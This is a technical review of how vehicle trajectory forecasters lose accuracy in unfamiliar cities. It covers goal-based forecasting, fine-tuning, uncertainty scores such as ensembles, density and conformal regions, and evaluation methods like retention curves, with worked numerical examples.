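Goal-based forecasters first predict where a vehicle will be at the end of the horizon, then fill in the path. This should help in new places because the map limits the plausible destinations. *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2020) uses the centrelines of nearby lanes to generate possible paths for each vehicle at run time, then predicts a trajectory for each path and a probability for each goal. In a new city, the possible paths come from that city's map, whereas a fixed set of candidates would reflect the roads in the training data.

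Zhang and colleagues report that their model transfers better to a completely new city than existing methods do. They found that it was also more accurate in the cities it was trained on, both on nuScenes and on a large Uber dataset. However, the approach depends on a good map and on drivers following the lanes. For example, there may be no suitable centreline for a car that pulls out around a double-parked van.

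In 2025, Grimm, Abouelazm and Zöllner applied goal prediction to transfer between datasets. *COTTA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites their work for a 20% to 30% loss of accuracy, measured by brier-minFDE₆, when forecasters move from Argoverse 2 to nuScenes. UniTraj's three forecasters lose 21% to 30% against the native model in the same transfer. The cited figure therefore confirms the size of the problem, but it doesn't show that predicting goals reduces it.

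*Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction* (Lu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) combines goals with variational Bayes, which learns probability distributions over a model's unknown quantities instead of single values. Its model, GNeVA, describes the destination with several overlapping Gaussians, one for each likely intention. GNeVA predicts a distribution over the possible centres and spreads of these Gaussians and averages over it, which gives more probability to destinations far from the centres. An ordinary network would output a single centre and spread for each Gaussian, and might be overconfident about both on an unfamiliar road.

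The model also restricts what each quantity can depend on. The centre depends on the map and on traffic, because lanes determine where a car can go, but the spread depends only on how the road users have been moving. Lu and colleagues argue that uncertainty comes from traffic rather than from the fixed surroundings, and that a network given both could learn accidental links between a particular road layout and the spread. This assumption is debatable, since a car's path is harder to predict at a junction with five exits than on a straight road, but the model can represent that added uncertainty with several Gaussians.

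GNeVA was trained on Argoverse 1 and on INTERACTION, a set of drone recordings from the United States, China, Germany and Bulgaria. The table gives minFDE₆ at 3 s, in metres.

| Trained on | Tested on Argoverse 1 | Tested on INTERACTION |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | **1.06** | 0.91 |
| INTERACTION | 1.34 | **0.64** |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model loses more accuracy when it moves from INTERACTION to Argoverse, and attribute this to Argoverse's greater diversity. Compared with the native models, though, the losses in the two directions are almost the same in metres (0.28 m and 0.27 m), and the percentage loss is smaller for the move to Argoverse (26%) than for the move to INTERACTION (42%).

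The choice of baseline also affects the loss measured in their test of road types within INTERACTION. A model trained only on intersections had a minFDE₆ of 1.41 m on intersections and 1.56 m on roundabouts, which they describe as a loss of about 10%. A model trained on roundabouts achieved 1.08 m on roundabouts, so the intersection model's loss relative to it is 44%. The roundabout model scored 1.39 m on intersections, which is no loss relative to the intersection model.

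When tested on the dataset it was trained on, GNeVA predicts final positions as accurately as the older models that Lu and colleagues compare it with, but its average error along the path is higher. On Argoverse, its minADE₆ is 0.78 m, against 0.71 m for LaneGCN, a forecaster from 2020. No other forecaster went through the same cross-dataset test, so it is impossible to tell whether the Bayesian treatment, the use of goals or the choice of datasets kept GNeVA's loss of accuracy moderate.

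### Fine-tuning on local data

A company with some local recordings can continue training an existing forecaster on them. This should work because much of what a forecaster learns, such as how cars brake or follow lanes, applies everywhere, so the local data is needed only to correct the rest.

Park and colleagues took a QCNet trained on Argoverse 2 and adapted it to recordings from the South Korean cities of Daejeon and Sejong. They compared four ways of doing this, using 2 s of history to predict vehicle trajectories over the next 4 s. One was to freeze the encoder, which converts the scene into an internal representation, and retrain only the decoder, which converts that representation into trajectories.

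| Training | minADE | minFDE |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 only (zero-shot) | 0.767 m | 1.460 m |
| Korean data only | 0.540 m | 2.720 m |
| Argoverse 2, then all parts on Korean data | 0.205 m | 0.721 m |
| Argoverse 2, then only the decoder on Korean data | 0.182 m | 0.444 m |

Retraining only the decoder gave the best result, with a final error 70% lower than in the zero-shot test. Park and colleagues emphasise a larger reduction, 84% compared with training on Korean data alone, but that baseline looks faulty. Its final error is larger than the zero-shot model's and five times its average error. A forecast with the wrong acceleration would have a final error only about three times the average, because the error grows with the square of time.

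The 70% may also overstate how much the forecaster learned about Korean traffic. QCNet had trained on 5 s of history but received only 2 s in the new dataset, so fine-tuning would have adapted it to the shorter input as well as to the roads. In addition, two vehicles recorded all the data on predefined routes, so the test set probably includes streets from the training set.

The benefit of freezing the encoder is plausible because the local data is repetitive. The roughly 494,000 training trajectories come from only 28,800 recorded frames, about 17 per frame. Retraining the whole network on them could easily overfit it to a few situations. With more varied local data, full retraining might do better.

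A forecaster's initial training also matters. Westny and colleagues fine-tuned models from several source datasets on Argoverse 1 and found that sources with a lower KL divergence from it generally gave better results. *Towards Generalizable Trajectory Prediction Using Dual-Level Representation Learning And Adaptive Prompting* describes *PerReg+*, a forecaster that first learns to reconstruct hidden pieces of trajectories and lanes, which lowered its error on smaller datasets by 6.8%. Adaptation then trains only a small set of additional inputs, called prompts, and keeps the main network frozen.

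Park and colleagues did not test the adapted QCNet on Argoverse 2 again, so any loss of accuracy there is unknown. Other experiments suggest that the loss could be large, because a network can lose what it learned earlier when it trains on new data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 WOMD cases and then fine-tuned it on Argoverse 2. Its brier-minFDE improved by 0.92 on Argoverse 2 and worsened by 0.52 on WOMD. When they reversed the order of the datasets, it improved by 2.06 on WOMD and worsened by 0.98 on Argoverse 2. Westny and colleagues found that forgetting tends to be worse between datasets with a higher divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.73. They calculated the correlation from only 20 pairs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 0.91.

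Training on old and new data together seems to avoid most of this loss. The AutoBot trained on 30,000 cases from each of the three datasets scored 2.80 on Argoverse 2 and 3.13 on WOMD. Fine-tuning AutoBot from WOMD to Argoverse 2 left it at 3.12 on Argoverse 2 and 3.74 on WOMD, assuming it started from its scores in the equal-size experiment. On the same assumption, fine-tuning from Argoverse 2 to WOMD gave a slightly better result on WOMD than combined training, 3.01 against 3.13, but a much worse one on Argoverse 2, 3.88 against 2.80. A company that still operates in its old cities could mix data from those cities into the new training set, or keep the original forecaster there and use the fine-tuned one only in the new city.

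## Ways to compute an uncertainty score for a forecast

Better training data and forecaster designs reduce the loss of accuracy in a new city but don't remove it, so an automated vehicle still needs an uncertainty score to warn it when a forecast is likely to be wrong. Researchers compute this score in five main ways.

| Basis of the score | Doubt it mainly captures | Extra work per forecast |
|---|---|---|
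| Spread of the forecaster's own output | Data uncertainty | Almost none |
| Disagreement among several models | Model uncertainty | A full run of each extra model |
| Distance from the training data | Model uncertainty | A small calculation |
| Predicted error | Both, without separating them | A run of a small network |
| Size of a conformal region | Both, without separating them | Almost none, given a set of past errors |

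### Spread in the forecaster's own output

The cheapest scores use numbers that the forecaster already produces. One is the entropy of the candidates' probabilities:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability and highest when all candidates are equally likely. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The forecast for the car with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for going straight, left and right has an entropy of 0.90 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three candidates.

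This entropy does not depend on where the candidates lie, so three nearly identical candidates with equal probabilities also reach 1.10 nats. Many forecasters therefore also predict a variance for each future position. For example, HiVT, which several studies of uncertainty build on, fits each point of a trajectory with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. Averaging these variances over time and candidates gives a score that depends on distance.

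Both scores mainly capture data uncertainty. The same network produces the forecast and its spread, so in a new city both can be wrong at once. A forecaster trained in Boston could confidently predict that a car turning left in Singapore will wait for oncoming traffic, although a left turn there doesn't cross any.

Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, try to obtain model uncertainty from a single run too. For each coordinate, their network outputs the predicted position and three further numbers, α, β and ν, which describe how sure it is of the position's mean and variance:

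data uncertainty = β / (α − 1)

model uncertainty = β / ((α − 1) ν)

With α = 3, β = 2 and ν = 4, the data uncertainty is 1 m² and the model uncertainty is 0.25 m². The number ν works like a count of the observations that support the prediction. A forecast takes 5.6 ms, which is almost nine times faster than methods that need several runs.

However, ν is also an output of a network trained on the source. Training penalises high confidence in wrong forecasts, but only for errors that occur in the training data, so ν isn't guaranteed to be low on unfamiliar roads. Marvi and colleagues tested the method on Argoverse 1 and 2, each time with a model trained on the dataset it was tested on. On Argoverse 2, they removed the most uncertain forecasts step by step and averaged the error that remained. This average was 0.32 m for their model and 0.37 m for HiVT, using HiVT's predicted spread as its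 uncertainty score. But their model was also more accurate before any removal, with a minADE of 0.83 m against 1.06 m. The average was 39% of the model's own minADE, compared with 35% for HiVT, so the lower error of 0.32 m doesn't show that the new score is better at finding bad forecasts.

### Disagreement among several models

Models that fit the training data equally well can still differ on cases unlike that data, and their disagreement can measure model uncertainty. A deep ensemble compares the forecasts of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to train because it uses one network, run several times with different random parts switched off.

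The simplest measure of disagreement is the variance of the predicted positions. But if every model predicts both a left and a right turn, this variance can be large even though the models agree. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024), in *Stochasticity in Motion*, therefore use entropy, which splits exactly into two parts:

total entropy = mean entropy of the models + mutual information

The entropy of the models' averaged prediction measures total uncertainty. The mean entropy of their individual predictions measures data uncertainty. The difference between the two, called mutual information, measures model uncertainty.

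Suppose two models give probabilities for "turn" and "straight":

| Model A | Model B | Average | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

In the first row, the averaged prediction has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats. Each model's own entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325 nats, which leaves 0.368 nats of mutual information. The second row has the same total entropy but no mutual information, because both models assign equal probability to the two manoeuvres. A planner that received only the total entropy could not distinguish disagreement between the models from a driver who might make either manoeuvre.

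The last row shows how these scores can fail in a new city. If both models are confidently wrong in the same way, the mutual information is zero and the total is low. This is a risk because ensemble members usually train on the same data. Five networks trained only on right-hand traffic may all expect a car in Singapore to keep to the right. Combining different designs could make shared errors less likely, but none of them would have seen left-hand traffic. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) warns that ensembles and dropout can stay overconfident under severe shift. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) judges that current forecasters often underestimate their uncertainty in novel scenes.

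### Why trajectory entropy needs sampling

Entropy is a short sum when the models assign probabilities to the same two options. Trajectories are continuous, so their entropy is an integral over every possible future. For a 6 s forecast at 10 Hz, which has 60 positions, the integral is over 120 coordinates. It has an exact formula for a single Gaussian but not for a mixture of several, because the logarithm of a sum does not separate into one term per Gaussian. Averaging the candidates' probabilities across models doesn't work either, because the second candidate may be a left turn in one model and a right turn in another.

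Distelzweig and colleagues estimate the entropies by drawing random samples:

1. For each model, they fit a mixture of Gaussians to the final positions of its candidates, or use the model's own mixture if it has one.
2. They draw the same number of end points from each mixture and pool them.
3. For the total entropy, they average the models' probability densities at each pooled point, take the negative logarithm, and average the result over all points.
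4. For the mean entropy, they do the same for each model with only its own density and its own points, then average over the models.
5. The difference between the two results is the mutual information.

For example, if three models assign densities of 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 per square metre to a sampled end point, their average is 0.05, and the point contributes −ln 0.05 = 3.0 nats to the average in the third step.

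The entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its unit, so measuring in feet rather than metres changes both entropies but not the mutual information. The estimated mutual information is a small difference between two noisy estimates, so it can be slightly negative when there are few samples. Because only the final positions are fitted, two models count as agreeing even if they predict different routes to the same place.

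Mutual information also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of models, which is 1.10 nats for the three-member ensembles in the study. Three sharp forecasts reach this limit once they no longer overlap, so the score may not distinguish a disagreement of 10 m from one of 40 m. Robust Imitative Planning, an older method, avoids this limit by measuring how much the models' log-probabilities for a trajectory vary, but on nuScenes its score followed the error less closely.

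The main computational burden of a deep ensemble is running its models. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) puts the extra running time of five models instead of one at 400%. A deep ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training, which dropout does not. Two ways to reduce the running time are to train one network to imitate the whole ensemble, and to let the members share everything except their last layer. The second option probably also makes all members more likely to make the same mistake in an unfamiliar scene, because they share its internal representation.

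### Distance from the training data

A vehicle can also ignore the forecast and check whether the scene resembles the training data. Raw scenes are hard to compare, so most methods compare features, the numbers that the forecaster's encoder computes. Wiederer and colleagues use 128 features per road user from a version of HiVT. They fit a mixture of six Gaussians to the features of the training cases and use the negative logarithm of the mixture's density as the score. For a single Gaussian feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the score would be 0.9 at the mean and 5.4 three standard deviations away.

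The calculation takes 0.05 ms on an ordinary processor and leaves the forecaster unchanged. It captures something close to model uncertainty, because a low density means that the training data contained few similar cases. It doesn't capture data uncertainty, so a T-junction with an even split between left and right turns gets a low uncertainty score if the training data contained many such junctions.

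In a new city, the score can be high for a scene that is easy to forecast, such as an empty street with lane markings unlike those in the training data. A low score for an unfamiliar scene is more dangerous. This can happen because training encourages the encoder to keep only the information that helped it forecast in the source data. If all the training traffic kept to the right, the encoder may not represent the side of the road separately, and a scene from Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left, could have features close to those of the training scenes.

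De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) provide some evidence in *Forecasting the Past* that encoder features can miss an unfamiliar manoeuvre. They removed one kind of motion from the Argoverse 1 training data, trained HiVT on the rest, and tested whether various scores were higher for the removed kind. The table gives the chance that a random unfamiliar case receives a higher score than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

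| Motion missing from training | Kernel density | One-class support vector machine | Isolation forest | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 56% | 56% | 61% | 71% |
| Left turns | 55% | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| High speeds | 71% | 62% | 65% | 79% |

The first three scores are different measures of how unusual the encoder's features are. They detect high speeds moderately well but turns only slightly better than guessing. The encoder may not be the only cause of the poor result on turns, because the test seems to classify turns by the whole trajectory, including the 3 s to be forecast, and no score can detect a turn that has not begun.

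The paper's own method computes the gradient score. It divides the observed past into two halves and trains a small network to predict the second half from the encoder's features for the first. Because the second half is already in the past, the vehicle can compute the prediction error immediately. The score is the size of the gradient of that error, which shows how much the network's internal values would have to change to fit the case. In a driving simulator, the calculation took 3 to 4 ms.

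The method's detection rates on Argoverse are the best in the table, but unfamiliar cases there often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, and the method relies on the opposite. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training had not converged properly after they removed so much data. Because the detection rates are above 70% despite the reversed gradients, they seem to have treated a low score as the warning on this dataset. A company entering a new city would have to know beforehand whether a high or a low score signals an unfamiliar case.

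Choosing a score's settings raises a similar problem. Wiederer and colleagues chose six Gaussians because six worked best for detecting the shifted cases in their validation data. A company without recordings from the new city can't tune its score this way.

### A second network that predicts the error

A direct way to get a score that is high when the error is high is to train a second network to predict the error. The developer runs the trained forecaster on recorded cases, computes its errors, and trains the second network to predict them from the encoder's features. Wiederer and colleagues use a three-layer network with 5,712 parameters that runs in 0.09 ms. Together with the density score, it adds about 5% to the forecaster's running time.

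The network predicts the logarithm of a weighted error, which is the sum of each candidate's average displacement error multiplied by its probability. For the left-turning car in the worked example, whose candidates had average errors of 7 m, 1 m and 8 m, the weighted error is 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 5.3 m. Taking the logarithm keeps a few very large errors from dominating training.

If the second network were trained to predict minADE, its target for this car would be 1 m, because one of the candidates was nearly right. Marvi and colleagues found that error prediction performed better relative to other scores when they used the probability-weighted error instead of minADE. The second network should learn from cases that the forecaster did not train on, because the forecaster's errors on its training cases tend to be too small, and a network that learns from them will underestimate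 errors on new cases.

A predicted error doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. This isn't a problem if the score is only used to set how much a planner relies on a forecast, but it makes the score little help to a company deciding where to record more data.

In a new city, the second network has to generalise from the source data just as the forecaster does. If every error there is 50% larger than for similar scenes in the source data, the predicted errors will be one third too low, but the score will still rank the forecasts correctly. The ranking fails when scenes that were easy in the source data become hard. For example, if plain four-way junctions produced small errors throughout the training data, the network will predict a small error at such a junction in Singapore, even if the forecaster puts every candidate trajectory on the wrong side of the road. Density scores measure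 how unfamiliar a scene is but don't estimate the size of the error. Wiederer and colleagues found no single score that did well at both detecting unfamiliar scenes and estimating error, so they use both kinds of score.

### Conformal regions sized from past errors

The scores above do not state how often the forecast will be right. Conformal prediction turns a forecast into a region meant to contain the true position with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The usual method, split conformal prediction, needs a calibration set of n cases that the forecaster did not train on:

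1. Compute the forecaster's error for each calibration case, for example the distance between the predicted and true end points.
2. Sort the errors and take the one at rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For every new forecast, draw a circle of radius q around the predicted end point.

With 999 calibration cases, q is the 900th smallest error. A new true position is then guaranteed to fall inside its circle with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee holds for any forecaster, however bad, and for any distribution of errors, as long as the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest.

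*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to nuScenes with a forecaster that assumes constant speed and heading for 6 s. The circles contained 90.1% of the true positions on average, as they should, but their radius was 24 m, large enough to cover several lanes and the pavements beside them. The method guarantees only how often the region contains the true position, so a poor forecaster produces a region that is valid but too large to be useful.

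The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. When Long and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of 1,000 cases each, 55% of the resulting circles reached 90% coverage. A stricter rule, designed to reach 90% coverage for nine calibration sets in ten, increased the average radius only from 24.0 m to 24.8 m.

A circle of constant size cannot work as an uncertainty score, because it is the same for every forecast. To make the size vary, the developer divides each calibration error by another score, σ, before finding q, and then gives each forecast a region of size q × σ. The score σ can be a predicted spread or the disagreement of an ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) calibrates the spread from dropout and from a deep ensemble this way, which brings the coverage of both close to the 95% target. Conformal calibration corrects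 the size of the regions, but it ranks the forecasts exactly as σ did, because every σ is multiplied by the same q.

### How a change of city breaks the guarantee

Calibration cases from one city and forecasts in another are generally not exchangeable. Suppose errors at home follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 m. Small errors are then common, and 90% are below ln 10 = 2.30 m, so the circle has that radius. In the new city, the errors keep the same kind of distribution but their mean is 31% higher. The circle now contains

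1 − exp(−2.30 / 1.31) = 0.83

of the true positions. The share of misses has risen from 10% to 17%, although nothing in the region's size warns of it. If the mean error doubled, coverage would fall to 68%.

A real shift can reduce coverage more than this formula predicts. Long and colleagues calibrated the constant-velocity forecaster on nuScenes vehicles that drove straight and tested it on turning ones. The 90th-percentile error rose by 47%, from 20.2 m to 29.7 m. If the errors were exponentially distributed, this increase would give a coverage of 79%, but the measured coverage was 67%.

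The constant-velocity forecaster's errors were about the same in Boston and Singapore, with 90% of them below 23.9 m in one city and 23.7 m in the other. This doesn't show that learned forecasters would transfer as well, because a constant-velocity forecast uses nothing learned from Boston that could be wrong in Singapore.

Coverage in a new city depends on how the forecaster's error there compares with its error in its home city, not with the error of a model trained in the new city. If traffic in the new city is easier to predict, the forecaster's regions can be too large even though a model trained there would be much more accurate. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example of overly large regions on nuScenes, where regions calibrated on traffic below 5 m/s covered 99.8% of the faster cases, against a target of 90%. The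 paper counts this as coverage preserved under shift, but regions that are too large can make a planner brake unnecessarily.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that no method can guarantee coverage in an arbitrary new city. The loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of errors, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. In the exponential example, this distance is 0.10, which guarantees coverage of at least 80%, and the actual coverage is 83%. The distance is hard to estimate without knowing the distributions. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) derives a related bound that depends on changes in the errors rather than in the raw data, so unfamiliar-looking streets do not reduce coverage if the distribution of errors stays the same.

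### Repairing the regions

One repair gives more weight to calibration cases that are typical of the new city. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes the standard weight, which is the probability of a scene in the new city divided by its probability in the original city. If turns make up 10% of cases in the original city and 20% in the new one, each turn gets a weight of 2 and every other case gets a weight of 0.89. This works if only the mix of scenes changes, but fails if drivers behave differently in the same scene, as with Pittsburgh's local custom at left turns. It also fails for scenes that never occur in the original city, because there are no calibration cases to reweight.

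Another repair enlarges the regions by an assumed amount of shift. For the turning vehicles, Long and colleagues allowed 5% of the errors to change arbitrarily and the rest to grow by up to 5 m. Coverage rose from 67% to 90.5%, and the radius grew from 20 m to 30 m. But the user has to choose the amount of shift in advance, and estimating it from data remains an open problem.

The most reliable fix is to recalibrate on local recordings. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* tests pedestrian forecasters on scenes they did not train on, using half of each scene's cases for calibration and the other half for testing. Average coverage over five scenes was 90.9%. Recalibrating restores exchangeability without retraining the forecaster, so it changes the prediction regions but leaves the forecast errors as large as before. A few hundred cases may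 be enough if they represent the whole city, but not if they all come from one junction.

### CUQDS: updating the region after every forecast

A vehicle can also adjust its regions as it drives, because a few seconds after each forecast it sees where the other road users went. *CUQDS* (Huang, He and Miao, AAAI 2025) presents a method of this kind. The first of its two parts, a Gaussian process (a statistical model based on similarity between cases), estimates a spread σ for each forecast. It compares the road user's past track with a small set of tracks that summarise the training data, and σ grows as the similarity falls. The Gaussian process doesn't use the map, so an unfamiliar road layout can raise σ only by changing how vehicles have been moving.

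The second part updates the multiplier q after every forecast:

new q = old q + η × (average miss rate so far − target miss rate)

For example, suppose the target miss rate is 10%, the step size η is 0.5, and 25% of the true positions have fallen outside their regions. Then q rises by 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.075. The regions keep growing until the average miss rate reaches the target, and shrink if it falls below. The calculation takes almost no computation time.

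Huang and colleagues tested CUQDS with several forecasters on Argoverse 1. The table shows the share of true trajectories that fell inside the regions, against a target of 90%.

| Forecaster | Gaussian process without calibration | Gaussian process with updates (CUQDS) |
|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 60% | 83% |
| LaneGCN | 50% | 75% |
| LBA | 57% | 72% |
| LBF | 57% | 72% |

The updates help every forecaster, but none reaches 90%. Huang and colleagues tested on the official validation set, which has new streets but no new city, because it comes from the two training cities, Miami and Pittsburgh. The dataset also consists of separate 5 s recordings, so running through them one after another doesn't reproduce a car that gradually gathers experience in one place.

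With LaneGCN, they also tried a fixed q from ordinary split conformal prediction, which covered only 40% of the true trajectories. They present this as evidence that the updates adapt to shift, but new streets in familiar cities are unlikely to cause a fall from 90% to 40%. If the errors divided by σ were exponentially distributed, they would have to be about 4.5 times as large in the test as in calibration, while LaneGCN's minADE₆ in the test was an ordinary 0.70 m. A mismatch in how σ was computed is a more likely cause, since the paper gives one formula for the variance in training and validation and another for testing. The updates would partly correct such a mismatch, which is useful but is little evidence that they would adapt to a change of city.

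Even with a better test, updating would control only the average miss rate over time, so regions that are too large on straight roads could make up for regions that are too small at junctions. It would also respond only after errors have occurred. The same is true of Guo and Su's monitor, which adds up the differences between the pattern of recent errors and the pattern from the training data, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. On nuScenes, the area under its detection curve was 0.89, against 0.69 for a density score on encoder features and 0.64 for the likelihood of the forecaster's output. The monitor has the advantage of using the true errors, but it can't warn about the first bad forecasts in a new city.

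## Ways to test whether uncertainty rises with error

A score that looks sensible on paper still has to prove itself on forecasts whose true outcomes are known. Published tests measure three different properties, and a score can have one without the others:

- Ranking: within the new city, do forecasts with higher scores have larger errors?
- Level: if the errors are larger on average in the new city than at home, are the scores larger too?
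- Shift detection: does the score alone reveal whether a forecast comes from the new city or from home?

In this invented case, the ranking is perfect but the level is wrong:

| | Error at home | Score at home | Error in new city | Score in new city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0.5 m | 1 | 1 m | 1 |
| Gentle bend | 1 m | 2 | 2 m | 2 |
| Busy junction | 3 m | 3 | 6 m | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 m | 2 | 3 m | 2 |

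In both cities, a higher score means a larger error. But the errors double in the new city while the scores, which average 2, stay the same, so the scores can't be used to detect the change of city. A planner that accepts every forecast with a score below 2.5 would accept errors of up to 1 m in the original city and 2 m in the new one.

A score can also detect the shift to a new city without distinguishing between forecasts there. If it were 1 for every forecast in the home city and 10 for every forecast in the new one, it would detect the shift perfectly and rise with the average error, but it would not help a planner decide which forecasts in the new city to trust. A good score also need not rise in every new place. The constant-velocity forecaster of Long and colleagues did equally well in Boston and Singapore, so a higher score in Singapore would have been a false alarm.

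Real scores show the same split. In *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving* (2023), Shao, Xu and colleagues trained five models on data from a Chinese junction to predict whether a road user would go straight, turn left, turn right or stop. They tested the models on data from junctions in Bulgaria and the United States, where accuracy was lower. Each ranking figure below is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction had higher total entropy than a randomly chosen correct one.

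| Junction | Ranking by total entropy | Average total entropy | Average mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (home) | 91.1% | 0.318 | 0.068 |
| Bulgaria | 91.4% | 0.299 | 0.100 |
| United States | 79.2% | 0.429 | 0.148 |

Total entropy ranked the predictions as well in Bulgaria as at the home junction, but its average fell even though the models made more mistakes. In the United States, its average rose but the ranking got worse. Mutual information, which measures disagreement among the models, rose at both new junctions but ranked the predictions less well than total entropy at all three.

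Malinin and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the weather part of Shifts, where ten models forecast temperatures. A measure of the models' disagreement detected unfamiliar climates and seasons better than total variance did (80% against 66%, where guessing would score 50%), but it was worse at identifying poor forecasts. The best score therefore depends on which of the three properties the user needs.

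### Retention curves

Shifts tests ranking mainly with the retention curve. The tester sorts the forecasts by uncertainty score, replaces the most uncertain one with the true trajectory, which counts as zero error, and recomputes the average error over all forecasts. The tester keeps replacing forecasts in this order until no original forecast remains, then plots the average error against the share of forecasts kept. R-AUC is the area under this curve, and lower is better.

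Suppose five forecasts have errors of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2 and 6 m. Their average error is 2 m. A perfect ranking puts the forecast with the 6 m error first, and setting that error to 0 lowers the average to (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 + 0) / 5 = 0.8 m.

| Forecasts kept | Perfect ranking | Random ranking (on average) | Reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 4 | 0.8 m | 1.6 m | 1.9 m |
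| 3 | 0.4 m | 1.2 m | 1.8 m |
| 2 | 0.2 m | 0.8 m | 1.6 m |
| 1 | 0.1 m | 0.4 m | 1.2 m |
| 0 | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| R-AUC | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Each step covers a fifth of the horizontal axis. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.2 × (2.0/2 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.5 for perfect ranking. Random ranking gives a straight line down to zero, so its area is always half the average error.

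The curve can more safely be read as the error from forecasts that carry no warning, averaged over all forecasts, than as Malinin and colleagues describe it. They describe a model that can ask a human for the right answer in difficult cases. That assumption is convenient but unrealistic for driving, because a remote operator doesn't know where the other cars will go either.

### Separating ranking from accuracy

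R-AUC measures accuracy and ranking together. If all five errors double and the ranking stays perfect, R-AUC rises from 0.5 to 1.0, the same as for random ranking of the original errors. A forecaster with an average error of 0.8 m and a score that ranks errors at random has an R-AUC of 0.4, better than the 0.5 of the less accurate forecaster with perfect ranking. Malinin and colleagues combine the two deliberately, because a forecaster is safer if it makes smaller errors or flags the large ones. But R-AUC will normally rise in a new city because the errors do, even if the score ranks them as well as before.

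To isolate the ranking, divide the improvement over random ranking by the largest improvement possible:

normalised score = (R_random − R_score) / (R_random − R_perfect)

This ratio is 1 for perfect ranking, 0 for random ranking and −1 for reversed ranking. In the example with doubled errors, it is (2.0 − 1.0) / (2.0 − 1.0) = 1, as it was before the doubling. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) calls this ratio the "prediction rejection ratio", and *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) applies it to squared errors.

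The normalised score is unstable when all errors are nearly equal, because perfect ranking is then hardly better than random ranking and the formula divides by a number close to zero. It also depends on which cases go into the test. Malinin and colleagues recommend including both familiar and shifted cases, but mixing them can hide a failure of level. In the invented example with two cities, the six forecasts together have a high normalised score of 0.87 if tied uncertainty scores count as random order, even though the uncertainty score didn't rise at all in the new city. A tester should therefore also compute the curve for each city separately and report the average errors and uncertainty scores beside it.

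### Curves that drop the rejected forecasts

Some papers remove the uncertain forecasts instead of replacing them, and average the error over only those that remain. Shao and colleagues do this with what they call the cut-off curve. For the five forecasts above, perfect ranking then gives averages of 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.5 m. The average of an empty set is undefined, so the simplest summary is the mean of these five values:

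| Treatment of rejected forecasts | Perfect | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by the truth | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Dropped | 0.93 | 2.0 | 3.48 |

Both rows use the same forecasts and uncertainty scores, so areas can't be compared between papers that use different conventions. Normalising doesn't fully solve this. If the forecasts with errors of 2 m and 6 m trade places in the uncertainty ranking, the normalised score is 0.68 with replacement and 0.81 with dropping.

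The area for a random ranking shows which convention a paper used, because it is half the average error with replacement and the full average error with dropping. Wiederer and colleagues almost certainly used replacement, since their random ranking has an area of 0.536, exactly half their forecaster's average error of 1.072 m. Their text, however, describes dropping: they write that they discard the most uncertain cases and average over the rest.

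Both conventions are acceptable. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that dropping is suitable at one fixed threshold, to show how reliable the accepted predictions are. They object to averaging the results of dropping over all thresholds because this gives too much weight to errors in the forecasts with the lowest uncertainty. With 1,000 forecasts, an error in the most confident forecast counts about 11 times as much as the same error in the middle of the ranking if forecasts are dropped, and about twice as much if they are replaced.

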